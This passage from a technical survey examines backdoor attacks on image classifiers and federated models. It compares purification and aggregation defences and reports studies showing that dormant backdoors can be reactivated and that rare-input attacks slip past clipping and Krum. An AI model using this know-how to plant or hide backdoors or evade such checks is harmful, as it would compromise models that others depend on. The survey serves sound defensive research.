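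Abad and colleagues then tested 16 defences themselves on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, using three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. The five attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus. AdvDoor adds the same optimised perturbation to every image, and Narcissus uses poisoned images that keep their correct labels. Their 2,798 completed runs took more than 170 days of computing time. This total excludes Neural Cleanse, which they tested only as a detector. It found BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors but missed Narcissus.

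Two of the 16 defences, NAD and I-BAU, are purification methods described earlier. The table gives their clean accuracy and ASR, averaged over attacks and networks.

| Share of training images poisoned | NAD, CIFAR-100 | I-BAU, CIFAR-100 | NAD, ImageNet-1K | I-BAU, ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% / 0.6% | 39.6% / 0.6% | 0.1% / 50.0% | 1.2% / 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 65.1% / 32.0% | 39.4% / 24.6% | 0.1% / 42.9% | 2.1% / 0.1% |
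| 1% | 64.5% / 33.2% | 40.2% / 24.6% | 0.1% / 50.0% | 2.1% / 0.9% |
| 5% | 61.8% / 20.5% | 38.6% / 25.9% | 0.1% / 50.0% | 1.7% / 4.4% |
| 20% | 62.1% / 25.0% | 38.2% / 26.2% | 0.1% / 50.0% | 1.0% / 0.3% |

On CIFAR-100, the four networks averaged about 80% accuracy with no attack and no defence. NAD therefore lowered a clean model's accuracy by roughly 12 percentage points, and I-BAU halved it. In their inventors' tests on CIFAR-10, both methods usually lowered accuracy by only a few points. The loss on clean models matters because an owner who purifies a model as a precaution usually doesn't know whether it has a backdoor. Most of the surveyed papers do not discuss how their defences affect clean models.

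The ASR figures for CIFAR-100 need more care, because some of the attacks were weak before any defence was applied. On the three convolutional networks, the average ASR was only 37% to 51% for Blended and 34% to 48% for WaNet, but above 97% for BadNets. The average over all attacks and networks was about 74%, and reducing ASR from there to 25% is a smaller achievement than reducing it to 25% from nearly 100%.

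The average also combines very different outcomes for different attacks. NAD reduced the ASR of patches and other simple added patterns to 1% or less, but Narcissus was much harder to remove. Most defences that suppressed it also reduced clean accuracy to below 10%. Even so, Abad and colleagues rate NAD as the best defence overall on CIFAR-100.

### The collapse on ImageNet-1K

Both methods ruined the ImageNet-1K networks, which had been about 58% to 82% accurate. With 1,000 classes, NAD's accuracy of 0.1% is what a network would get by giving every image the same label. Such a network has an ASR of 100% if that label is the attacker's and about 0% otherwise. This probably explains why the average ASR after NAD was almost always exactly 50%, even when nobody had poisoned the data. The figure is therefore not evidence about the backdoor. I-BAU's ASR of 0.1% to 4.4% would look excellent if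 clean accuracy were not reported.

Abad and colleagues also measured how consistent each defence was across datasets, using the average absolute difference between its ASR on each dataset and its mean ASR. If a defence leaves an ASR of 2%, 20% and 50% on three datasets, the mean is 24%, the differences are 22, 4 and 26 points, and the score is 17.3. Lower scores mean more consistent results. I-BAU had one of the three lowest scores, but its consistency is of little value because it makes the ImageNet-1K networks useless.

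Despite the collapse, either method might still work on large datasets with different settings. Abad and colleagues used the defaults in each method's published code, and they acknowledge that this probably understates what several defences can do. NAD is sensitive to its distillation weight, so a poor default is a plausible cause. A defender would notice an accuracy of 0.1% immediately and could try other settings. Failures like those in the CIFAR-10 tests are much harder to notice because clean accuracy stays high while the backdoor survives.

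A single run can also hide a defence's failures. Abad and colleagues ran one test ten times, with a BadNets backdoor in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% of the images poisoned. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate (ASR) varied widely for more than half of them. Suppose a method leaves an ASR of 2% in seven of ten runs and 90% in the other three. A paper reporting one run would probably show 2%, although the average is 28%. An owner who used the method once would have a 30% chance of keeping a working backdoor.

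### Reading a near-zero ASR

A paper that introduces a method and reports a near-zero attack success rate (ASR) shows that the method can suppress the tested attacks on the tested networks with the chosen settings. To judge whether the method would work elsewhere, a reader needs to know the ASR before the defence, the clean accuracy afterwards and how much both varied between runs. How the researchers chose the settings matters just as much. If they used the real trigger to find the best settings, a defender without that trigger should expect a worse result.

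*Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) argues that overall clean accuracy does not show whether a repaired model has kept its earlier abilities. A network might classify 940 of 1,000 clean images correctly both before and after purification, but get 50 images wrong that it used to get right and 50 right that it used to get wrong. If most of the newly misclassified images were stop signs, the accuracy figure would not reveal that the network had become worse at recognising them. Similarly, a low ASR does not show that a backdoor has been removed, since researchers have reactivated backdoors in models that seemed clean.

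Comparisons between methods are also hard to interpret. If researchers tune their own method but run NAD or I-BAU with default settings, part of the difference comes from the tuning. Abad and colleagues recommend using default settings for every method or tuning them all with equal effort. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024), the largest benchmark, compared 16 purification methods in 122,236 experiments, with eight attacks, three datasets and four network designs. Most of the newer methods were not substantially better or more consistent than two early ones, which gives some reason to doubt the improvements that papers usually report when they introduce a new method.

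These benchmarks cover centrally trained image classifiers, not models from federated training. Researchers sometimes use a purification method as a baseline for federated defences, where it may do poorly mainly because the server has too little clean data. NAD, for example, did much worse with 1% of the training data than with 5%, even in its inventors' tests. A fair comparison would give the purification method suitable settings and as much clean data as its inventors recommend, or state that the server could not have that much.

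## What remains in a purified model

Even when purification brings the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero, the weights that responded to the trigger may have changed very little. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) measured how much of the backdoor remains by comparing the neurons of purified and backdoored networks. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) briefly retrained purified networks to see whether the backdoor came back. The lead authors had earlier developed FT-SAM and FST respectively, and both papers criticise those methods, among others.

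### The backdoor existence coefficient

Zhu and colleagues measure what is left of a backdoor in three steps:

1. In each layer of the backdoored network, they find the neurons whose output changes most when the trigger is added to an image.
2. They run triggered images through the backdoored network, the purified one and a clean one, and compare the outputs of these neurons. Their measure of similarity, centred kernel alignment, is 1 when the outputs are identical.
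3. They rescale the similarity in each layer so that the clean network scores 0 and the backdoored one scores 1, then average over the layers.

If $S_{D,A}^{(l)}$ is the similarity between the purified and backdoored networks in layer $l$, and $S_{C,A}^{(l)}$ the similarity between the clean and backdoored ones, the backdoor existence coefficient over $N$ layers is

$$\rho_{\mathrm{BEC}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{S_{D,A}^{(l)} - S_{C,A}^{(l)}}{S_{A,A}^{(l)} - S_{C,A}^{(l)}}$$

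where $S_{A,A}^{(l)}$, the similarity of the backdoored network to itself, is 1. Suppose a network has two layers. In the first, the purified network has a similarity of 0.8 and the clean one 0.3, which gives 0.5/0.7 = 0.71. In the second, the similarities are 0.6 and 0.4, which gives 0.2/0.6 = 0.33. The coefficient is 0.52, so by this measure about half of the backdoor is still there.

Many purified networks had high coefficients although their ASR was close to zero. The coefficient was relatively low after I-BAU, FT-SAM and SAU, and notably high after FST. Zhu and colleagues suggest that FST mainly disconnects the backdoor by resetting the last layer, while the other three methods resemble adversarial training. Defenders can't use the coefficient to check a purified network, because calculating it requires the trigger and a clean network for comparison. A network with a high coefficient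 also won't necessarily misbehave, since the backdoor neurons may still respond to the trigger without affecting later layers.

### Altering the trigger

If those neurons still respond, a slightly different trigger might activate the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a PreAct-ResNet18 network and seven backdoor attacks, giving the defender 5% of the clean data. They considered three kinds of attacker. The first knows the purified weights, the second can only send inputs and see the model's scores, and the third develops the modified trigger on other purified models. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR).

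| Method | Original trigger | Altered, weights known | Altered, queries only | Altered, prepared on other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2% | 97.6% | 71.6% | 99.2% |
| NAD | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% | 99.5% |
| I-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% | 85.2% |
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% | – |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% | 80.6% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% | 70.3% |

The last column leaves out FT-SAM because its published figures for every attack are identical to those for I-BAU with known weights, probably because of a copying error. The column also uses a different limit on the size of the change, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

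These figures overstate how much of the backdoor survives, because small, carefully chosen changes to an input can fool clean networks too. In the same CIFAR-10 setting, the altered triggers had an ASR of 85.0% on clean networks and 93.9% on purified ones when the attacker knew the weights. When the attacker could only query the network, the ASRs were 57.0% and 59.9%. The difference was larger on Tiny ImageNet, where the ASRs were 39.8% on clean networks and 71.0% on purified ones with known weights, and 14.0% and 40.8% with queries only. For most attacks, the backdoor was easier to reactivate in networks with higher coefficients, which is better evidence that it was dormant, although only six defences were compared.

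Min and colleagues also altered triggered images, but ruled out changes that would fool a model without the backdoor. The ASR rose by 66 points on average on purified CIFAR-10 networks but stayed low on clean ones, which is stronger evidence that part of the backdoor remained. Changes prepared against one defence had an average ASR of 32.1% when used against others. They describe this as an attack through queries alone, but to prepare it the attacker needs a purified model that they can retrain.

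### Retraining on a few triggered images

Min and colleagues use the term "post-purification robustness" for a purified model's resistance to having its backdoor restored. To measure it, they retrain the model for five epochs on a small set of images, a few of which carry the trigger and the attacker's label, and measure the ASR again. They also retrain a clean network in the same way to show how much of the increase in ASR comes from learning the backdoor afresh.

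For CIFAR-10, the set had 1,000 images, of which 1 to 10 contained the trigger, depending on the attack. The original attacker had poisoned 2,500 images. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for ResNet-18 before and after retraining. BTI-DBF is a newer method that reconstructs the trigger. Exact purification is backdoor unlearning with the attacker's real trigger, and is included only for comparison.

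| Method | BadNets (5 triggered images) | Blended (1) | SSBA (10) | LC (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean network | 0.6% / 0.2% | 0.9% / 8.1% | 0.6% / 1.3% | 0.8% / 1.3% |
| ANP | 4.2% / 100% | 0.3% / 54.9% | 0.4% / 82.7% | 0.9% / 97.9% |
| I-BAU | 1.6% / 100% | 5.8% / 100% | 1.6% / 94.0% | 2.5% / 99.3% |
| FT-SAM | 2.1% / 100% | 2.0% / 78.9% | 4.8% / 72.2% | 3.1% / 97.9% |
| FST | 0.8% / 100% | 0.8% / 99.9% | 0.6% / 85.5% | 0.4% / 90.4% |
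| BTI-DBF | 1.1% / 100% | 0.0% / 99.8% | 2.5% / 68.6% | 2.6% / 100% |
| Exact purification | 0.9% / 1.1% | 3.4% / 4.9% | 0.5% / 2.5% | 0.5% / 0.4% |

Most of the backdoor came back after every practical purification method. A single triggered image restored the Blended backdoor almost completely in models purified with I-BAU, FST or BTI-DBF. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, 10 to 35 triggered images raised the attack success rate to between 38% and 100% after FT-SAM, FST and BTI-DBF, while the rate in clean networks stayed below 3%.

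With ResNet-50, however, the LC backdoor returned to an ASR of only 18.0% after FT-SAM and 23.7% after I-BAU. When the attacker had poisoned 1% of the training images, the Blended backdoor had an ASR of 0.8% after ANP and retraining, no higher than in a clean network. Purification can therefore remove a backdoor thoroughly in some cases, but the ASR before retraining does not show which cases these are. FST, for example, had the lowest average ASR of the five practical methods before retraining and the second highest after it.

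### The path back to the backdoored model

To explain why exact purification lasts, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each purified model, $W_1$, with those of the backdoored model it came from, $W_0$:

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1$$

The mixed model is the purified model at $t = 1$ and the backdoored one at $t = 0$. A weight of 2.0 in the backdoored model and 1.0 in the purified one becomes 1.5 at $t = 0.5$. With exact purification, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed at or below 2% until the mixture was more than 80% backdoored. With the other methods, it had typically risen above 20% by the time the mixture was a little more than half backdoored, so retraining doesn't have to move models purified by those methods far before the backdoor works again.

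Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), pushes the model further away from its old weights. It fine-tunes on clean images and on images with triggers reconstructed by BTI-DBF, all with correct labels:

$$\min_{W}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, L\Big(f\big(W + \rho\, \tfrac{W_0 - W}{\lVert W_0 - W\rVert_2};\, x\big),\, y\Big)$$

At each step, PAM temporarily moves the weights a distance $\rho$ towards the backdoored model, calculates the gradient there and applies it to the weights from before the move. If the current and backdoored models differ by (3, 4) in two weights, they are 5 apart, and with $\rho = 0.5$ the temporary move is (0.3, 0.4). The backdoor is stronger at that point, so the gradient gives more information about how to remove it. FT-SAM makes a similar move, but towards the most damaging weights nearby. Combining FT-SAM with BTI-DBF didn't help, as the ASR after retraining was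 still 92% to 100%.

In the ResNet-18 test above, PAM left an average ASR of 2.2% before retraining and 4.6% after it, and lowered clean accuracy from 94.6% to 92.7%. It did less well on Tiny ImageNet, where the average ASR after retraining was 7.5% and accuracy had fallen from 73.1% to 68.2%. The CIFAR-10 results are somewhat optimistic because Min and colleagues matched $\rho$ to the attack, as was done with $\beta$ for NAD. Against the Blended attack, raising $\rho$ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the ASR after retraining from 33.3% to 2.7% and lowered clean accuracy before retraining from 94.0% to 93.3%. They suggest choosing $\rho$ by the lowest acceptable accuracy, which is reasonable here because the larger value made the repair more lasting with only a small loss of accuracy.

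### Two defences from 2026

Two later methods are reported to prevent reactivation. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, CVPR 2026) introduces LMR, which works with logits, the scores that a network gives each class before turning them into probabilities. A trigger raises the score of the attacker's class above all the others. LMR is designed to keep that score so far below the others on clean images that the trigger can't make it the highest.

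LMR first identifies the attacker's class $c$ by unlearning clean images, as Reconstructive Neuron Pruning can. For every clean image from another class, it adds a penalty unless the logit $z_c$ is at least $m_1$ below the highest other logit:

$$L_{\mathrm{DSC}} = \max\big(0,\; z_c - \max_{j \ne c} z_j + m_1\big)$$

Suppose a picture of a dog has a logit of 6 for "dog" and 4 for "plane", the attacker's class. With the standard margin of 3, the penalty is 4 − 6 + 3 = 1, and it falls to zero once the lead of "dog" grows from 2 to 3. A trigger that raises "plane" by 2.5 would change the answer at the original lead, but not at the larger one. Two further terms keep the other classes accurate. LMR then deletes the inputs to the last layer whose weights for the attacker's class changed most during this training, and fine-tunes on clean images from all classes. With about 1% clean data, it lowered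 the average attack success rate of nine attacks on CIFAR-10 from 96.8% to 0.5%, and reduced accuracy by only half a percentage point.

*CL-Guard* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) first selects the 60% of neurons that contribute most to the network's predictions on clean images. It switches off the outputs of the rest and trains the network on clean data, which strengthens the selected neurons and weakens the link between the trigger and the others. This lowers accuracy, so CL-Guard then trains two overlapping networks together. One uses only the selected weights, the other uses all of them, and each learns partly from the other's predictions. CL-Guard updates the selection during this training so that useful weights can return, and the defender keeps the network that uses only the selected weights. With 10% of the clean data, the average attack success rate of 11 attacks on CIFAR-10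 fell from 97.2% to 2.6% with no average loss of accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet it fell to 2.1%, but accuracy dropped from about 57% to 52.5%.

Neither paper's main experiments include retraining on triggered images or altering the trigger, the two tests that revealed weaknesses in the earlier methods. Both papers use "reactivation" mainly to mean that the backdoor recovers while the defender fine-tunes on clean data. Xiao and colleagues, for instance, found that ASR was higher when they replaced their paired networks with ordinary fine-tuning. Resisting recovery during clean fine-tuning is a much easier test, since clean images contain nothing that teaches the backdoor again. The results for FST make it particularly important to test LMR, because both methods cut connections in the last layer and may leave the backdoor's features intact in earlier layers.

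### Quantised models

Owners often quantise a model before using it, which means storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory and time. With 8 bits, each weight takes one of 256 values. If the largest weight is 1.27 and the values are 0.01 apart, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.23. With 4 bits there are only 16 values, about 0.18 apart, and the same weight becomes 0.18.

In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested how this affects detection. They planted a BadNets backdoor in two networks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for German traffic signs, then used five defences as detectors on each. Fine-Pruning, for example, flagged a network if more than 0.1% of its neurons were dormant.

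| Precision | Detections, out of 10 | ASR, CIFAR-10 / traffic signs | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 / traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2 | 99.8% / 99.4% | 90.8% / 96.0% |
| 8 bits | 0 | 99.8% / 99.4% | 90.8% / 96.0% |
| 4 bits (simulated) | 1 | 91.0% / 99.3% | 52.7% / 95.6% |

All three detections came from Neural Cleanse, so the experiment provides little evidence about how quantisation affects the other four defences, which had already failed at full precision. On the full-precision CIFAR-10 network, Neural Cleanse found a patch of size 215.6 for the attacker's class, compared with a median of 282.1. On the 8-bit network, the size was 27.9 for all ten classes, which suggests that the search itself failed. Pandey and Ye attribute this result to gradients that no longer guide the search. A defender can avoid the problem by running Neural Cleanse before quantising, as they recommend.

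Checking only the full-precision model has its own risk, because some attackers design backdoors that stay dormant until someone compresses the model. Yang and colleagues tested two that appear after 8-bit quantisation and one that appears after pruning half of the network. The pruning backdoor had an ASR of 0.4% before compression and nearly 100% after it. They applied each defence to the uncompressed CIFAR-10 model and measured the ASR after compression:

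| Method | First quantisation backdoor | Second quantisation backdoor | Pruning backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.7% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Fine-Pruning | 84.0% | 8.5% | 83.0% |
| NAD | 1.1% | 19.7% | 27.3% |
| I-BAU | 10.2% | 10.3% | 76.2% |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 0.5% | 80.5% | 7.6% |
| LMR | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.5% |

The older methods give inconsistent results here. Even a tester who had the trigger would have seen nothing wrong before compression, so purification results for a full-precision model don't apply to a compressed copy, which needs its own test.

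### When the residue matters

The remnants of a backdoor are a risk when others will train the model further on unchecked data. A company might publish a purified model that users then fine-tune on images from the web, or a federation might purify its shared model and resume training with the attacker still among the clients. Language models raise the same concern, since some of their backdoors survive safety training.

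The residue may save such an attacker less work than the retraining results suggest. Min and colleagues used only five BadNets images on CIFAR-10 because ten would also have significantly raised the ASR of a clean network. For this attack, someone who can slip ten images into a fine-tuning set of 1,000 is therefore a danger to clean models as well as purified ones.

Residue also matters when an attacker can query the model and alter the inputs. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the attack that relied only on queries used up to 10,000 per image and needed the model's scores, so limiting queries and returning only the final label would probably make it harder. Neither measure stops an attacker who works out the alterations on their own models. Adding random noise to each input worked poorly as a defence. Even when the noise cut clean accuracy to about 70% or less, the attack success rate was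 still 57% to 75%.

The dormant backdoor does no harm if nobody will retrain the model and the attacker can use only the original trigger, such as stickers already placed on road signs. In that case, the ordinary ASR is the right measure.

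## Defences applied during federated training

A federated server can try to keep a backdoor out of the shared model instead of removing it later. Aggregation defences limit how far any client can change the shared model, reject updates that look unlike the rest, or give more weight to clients whose updates agree with a trusted update. Some newer defences apply purification techniques, such as unlearning and trigger reconstruction, in every training round.

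### Limiting each client's influence

The simplest limit is norm clipping. The norm of an update is its length when all its weight changes form one long vector. If client $k$ sends an update $u_k$ longer than a bound $M$, the server shortens it to $M$ and keeps its direction:

$$\mathrm{clip}(u_k) = \frac{u_k}{\max\big(1,\; \lVert u_k \rVert_2 / M\big)}$$

With $M = 1$, the update (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is.

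Clipping stops an attacker from outweighing the other clients with one enormous update, but it only slows an attacker who pushes the model in the same direction over many rounds. Suppose 20 clients with equal weight take part in every round, and each update is clipped to a maximum length of $M = 1$. One malicious client can move the average by at most 1/20 = 0.05 in a round. If its updates all point the same way for 100 rounds and honest clients don't undo them, it can move the model by 5, five times the longest update that any client can send. Updates in random directions would mostly cancel and move the model by only about 0.05 × √100 = 0.5.

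The server can also limit influence separately for each weight. Suppose five clients want to change a weight by 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 5.0. The ordinary mean is 1.16, almost all of it due to one client. The median is 0.2. The trimmed mean drops the $b$ lowest and $b$ highest of the $n$ values and averages the rest:

$$\mathrm{trim}_j = \frac{1}{n-2b} \sum_{i=b+1}^{n-b} u_{(i),j}$$

Here $u_{(i),j}$ is the $i$-th smallest of the changes that clients propose for weight $j$. With $b = 1$, the result is 0.23. These rules also ignore honest clients who are in the minority. If only two of 20 clients have data that requires changing a weight, and the others leave it alone, the median change is zero no matter how many times those two propose it.

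### Rejecting outliers

Krum compares whole updates. It gives each client a score, the sum of the squared distances from its update to the nearest others:

$$s_k = \sum_{j \in N_k} \lVert u_k - u_j \rVert_2^2$$

The set $N_k$ contains the $n - f - 2$ nearest updates, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ is the number of malicious ones the server expects. Krum uses only the update with the lowest score, and Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring ones. In this invented example with two weights, $n$ is 5 and $f$ is 1, so each score is the sum of two distances.

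| Client | Update | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| A, honest | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.03 |
| B, honest | (1.1, 0.0) | 0.06 |
| C, honest | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.06 |
| D, honest, with unusual data | (0.0, 1.0) | 3.62 |
| E, malicious, staying close to the others | (0.9, −0.1) | 0.06 |

Krum chooses A. If Multi-Krum keeps four updates, it rejects D and accepts E. Distance measures only how unusual an update is, so the rule works when attackers' updates differ from honest updates more than honest updates differ from one another.

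### Weighting clients by trust

FLTrust adds a reference point that the attacker doesn't control. The server trains the current model on a small clean dataset of its own to get an update $u_0$. Each client's trust score depends on the angle between its update and the server's:

$$\tau_k = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\langle u_k, u_0 \rangle}{\lVert u_k \rVert_2\, \lVert u_0 \rVert_2}\right), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{\sum_k \tau_k} \sum_k \tau_k\, \frac{\lVert u_0 \rVert_2}{\lVert u_k \rVert_2}\, u_k$$

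The fraction in $\tau_k$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for updates in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. FLTrust also rescales every update to the length of the server's, so nobody gains by sending a longer one.

If the server's update in the example is (1, 0), A and B get a trust score of 1, C and E get 0.99, and D gets 0. FLTrust fails here in the same way as Multi-Krum, but for a different reason. If the server's clean data included examples like D's, its update would point closer to D's, and D would get a positive score. The defence therefore depends on how well the server's small dataset represents all the clients.

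### Combining clustering, clipping and noise

*FLAME* (2021) uses three steps in each round, so that later ones can limit the damage when an earlier one misses an attacker:

1. The server calculates the cosine distance between every pair of client models, clusters the models and admits only one cluster.
2. It takes the median length $S_t$ of all the clients' updates and clips the admitted ones to that length.
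3. It averages them and adds random Gaussian noise to each weight, with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \lambda S_t, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2 \ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

The constants $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ come from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for hiding any one participant's influence. Smaller values mean more noise. If five updates have lengths 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 6.0, the bound is the median, 1.2, and the server shrinks the longest update to a fifth of its length if it admits it. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the noise has a standard deviation of $0.001 \times 1.2 = 0.0012$. As long as most clients are honest, attackers can't push the median length beyond the range of honest updates.

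In *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Gai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested FLAME and FLTrust against four attacks on three image datasets. FLAME kept the attack success rate (ASR) below 8% in 11 of the 12 tests, but the ASR was 38.0% for the BadNets attack on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, FLAME lowered clean accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points compared with plain averaging. FLTrust's ASR against BadNets on CIFAR-10 was 84.8%, compared with less than 8% for FLAME. The researchers invented a competing defence, which may have had better settings than FLAME and FLTrust.

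### Are clipping and a little noise enough?

Clipping and noise don't require the server to compare clients, so they would be especially useful if they worked alone. However, in an early study, *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), the attack still worked when the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a single round. Clipping bounds tight enough and noise strong enough to stop the attack also greatly reduced accuracy on the main task.

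In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) reached a more hopeful conclusion using more realistic data. They used EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits from 3,383 people, and treated each person as a client with about 100 images. Thirty clients took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s, so the trigger was a handwriting style instead of an added patch. Honest clients could also hold these 7s, correctly labelled.

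About 90% of honest updates had a length below 2 in most rounds. When every round included one attacker who knew the clipping bound and stayed within it, a bound of 3 weakened the attack and hardly affected the main task. With this bound, a single client can move the average by only 3/30 = 0.1 per round. A bound of 5 was too loose by itself, but adding a small amount of noise helped. Sun and colleagues call this "weak" differential privacy because the noise is too small to give much privacy. They also found that attacks worked less well when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious.

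*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the EMNIST experiment. Without a defence, the attack success rate (ASR) reached about 88% after 300 rounds. Clipping to a bound of 5 and adding noise reduced it to 16% with little effect on the main task. The same approach worked less well on text, where clipping left an ASR of 60% to 70% on Reddit comments and about 43% on tweets. Adding noise reduced the ASR on tweets to about 35%.

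In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) disputed the hopeful conclusion. Their attacker targets edge cases, natural inputs that are very unlikely to appear in the training data. On CIFAR-10, for example, the attacker tried to make the model label planes in Southwest Airlines livery as trucks. The original dataset contains no such planes, so honest clients have little data that would correct the error. The experiment used 200 clients, with ten in each round, and the attacker took part in one round out of ten.

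An attacker who could alter the update itself, and kept it small enough, got past all five defences tested: clipping, weak noise, Krum, Multi-Krum and RFA. RFA replaces the mean with the point that has the smallest total distance to all updates. Krum sometimes even strengthened the attack by selecting the malicious update and discarding the honest ones. An attacker who could only change the training data got past clipping and RFA, but not Krum or Multi-Krum. When attackers took part less often, the backdoor took longer to plant but still worked if training continued long enough, which is the same problem as the small, persistent pushes in the 20-client example.

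The choice of inputs seems to explain much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues found that their attack weakened as honest clients received more of the rare images with correct labels, but was still fairly strong when they held half of them. A later comparison by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FAROS*, supports this explanation. They tested the same defences against an attacker who sends an oversized update and one who targets rare inputs while staying close to the shared model. The table gives clean accuracy and ASR.

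| Defence | EMNIST, oversized update | EMNIST, rare inputs | CIFAR-10, oversized update | CIFAR-10, rare inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% / 95.7% | 99.1% / 88.4% | 85.2% / 65.2% | 88.2% / 63.7% |
| Clipping and weak noise | 98.7% / 9.2% | 98.7% / 85.0% | 81.3% / 19.1% | 72.1% / 15.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 98.3% / 35.9% | 97.4% / 30.0% | 83.2% / 2.9% | 85.9% / 56.7% |

On EMNIST, clipping and noise stopped most of the oversized-update attack but almost none of the rare-input attack. On CIFAR-10, they weakened the rare-input attack but also lowered clean accuracy by 16 points. Sun and colleagues' result therefore holds for attacks that depend on large updates or on inputs that honest clients also have, but not for attacks that use rare inputs.

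### Honest clients that look suspicious

A client that trains the model to label Southwest planes as planes and one that trains it to label them as trucks both send unusual updates, so the server has trouble telling the honest update from the malicious one. With non-IID data, many honest clients send unusual updates, like client D in the Krum example.

Wang and colleagues tested this by giving correctly labelled Southwest planes to ten honest clients. Krum never selected an update from any of them, and Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only when several of them were in the same round. In another test, one honest client among 90 had 588 extra pictures of planes from a different airline. Krum kept the backdoor out but also rejected this client, so the shared model did poorly on that airline's planes. Adding more noise also reduced accuracy on Southwest planes more than on ordinary ones.

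Severe skew can also make a defence fail completely. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2024), in *Identify Backdoored Model in Federated Learning via Individual Unlearning*, simulated 20 clients, four of them malicious, training on CIFAR-100. With evenly shared data, Multi-Krum held the ASR of a BadNets attack to 0.6%, and the model labelled 54.0% of triggered images correctly. When the clients had very different mixes of classes (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1), the model labelled only 0.4% of triggered images correctly, which suggests that Multi-Krum had failed to block the backdoor. Clean accuracy was 49.7%, so the model would have seemed to the server to work reasonably well. RFA failed more visibly, with clean accuracy falling to 15.1%.

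Excluding malicious clients can make a model less accurate, even when detection is perfect. In *DeTrigger*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2024) gave five honest clients only digits 0 to 6, while the five malicious clients also had digits 7 to 9. A hypothetical server that excluded every attacker reduced the ASR from 50.3% to 2.0%, but accuracy on digits 7 to 9 fell from 90.1% to 37.5% because only the attackers had examples of those digits. In a real federation, a hacked hospital might be the only one with patients who have a certain disease, and excluding it would prevent the model from learning from their data.

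### What the server can do under secure aggregation

Most of these rules don't work under secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates. Krum needs distances between updates, the median and trimmed mean need individual values, and FLTrust and FLAME need the direction of each update. If three clients propose changes of 0.2, 0.2 and 5.0, the server receives only the total, 5.4, which is the same as if each had proposed 1.8.

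Noise still works with secure aggregation, since the server can add it to the total. Clipping can work if each client clips its own update before masking it, but a malicious client may not do so. In 2019, Sun and colleagues suggested range proofs, with which a client proves that its update is within the bound without revealing it, but they considered doing this efficiently an open research problem. Clipping and noise are therefore the easiest aggregation defences to combine with secure aggregation, though attacks that use rare inputs can defeat them.

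### Unlearning each client's model

When the server can read individual updates, it can test clients' models as well as measure their updates. Xu and colleagues developed MASA, which tests how each client's model behaves when it unlearns the ordinary task and uses the results to decide which clients to exclude. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning uses the same kind of unlearning to find backdoor neurons in a finished model.

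The server first rebuilds each client's model and mixes in some of the average update $\bar u$:

$$\tilde w_k = w_t + \lambda u_k + (1-\lambda)\,\bar u$$

Without this mixing, a client that has seen only a few classes could unlearn only those, and would look unusual for that reason. Xu and colleagues recommend a $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 1, and use 0.7 in one of their non-IID tests. The server then trains each rebuilt model to make more errors on a small clean dataset, and adds up its loss along the way. Backdoored models reach a much higher loss, which Xu and colleagues attribute to their backdoor weights being less active on clean images. If $x_k$ is the total loss of client $k$, its score is

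$$c_k = \frac{x_k - \mathrm{median}(x)}{\sigma(x)},$$

where $\sigma(x)$ is the standard deviation of all the losses. Suppose five clients have losses of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 34. The median is 12 and the standard deviation is 9.1, so the last client scores 22/9.1 = 2.4 and the others score at most 0.1. With a threshold of 1, the server rejects only the last one.

When clients had similar data, MASA had little advantage. On CIFAR-10, its average ASR was 0.9%, compared with 1.0% for Multi-Krum and RFA. With the very uneven CIFAR-100 data on which Multi-Krum failed, MASA kept clean accuracy at 56.1%, and the model labelled 50.0% of triggered images correctly. MASA also still worked when 45% of the clients were malicious, whereas Multi-Krum failed once the share reached 30%.

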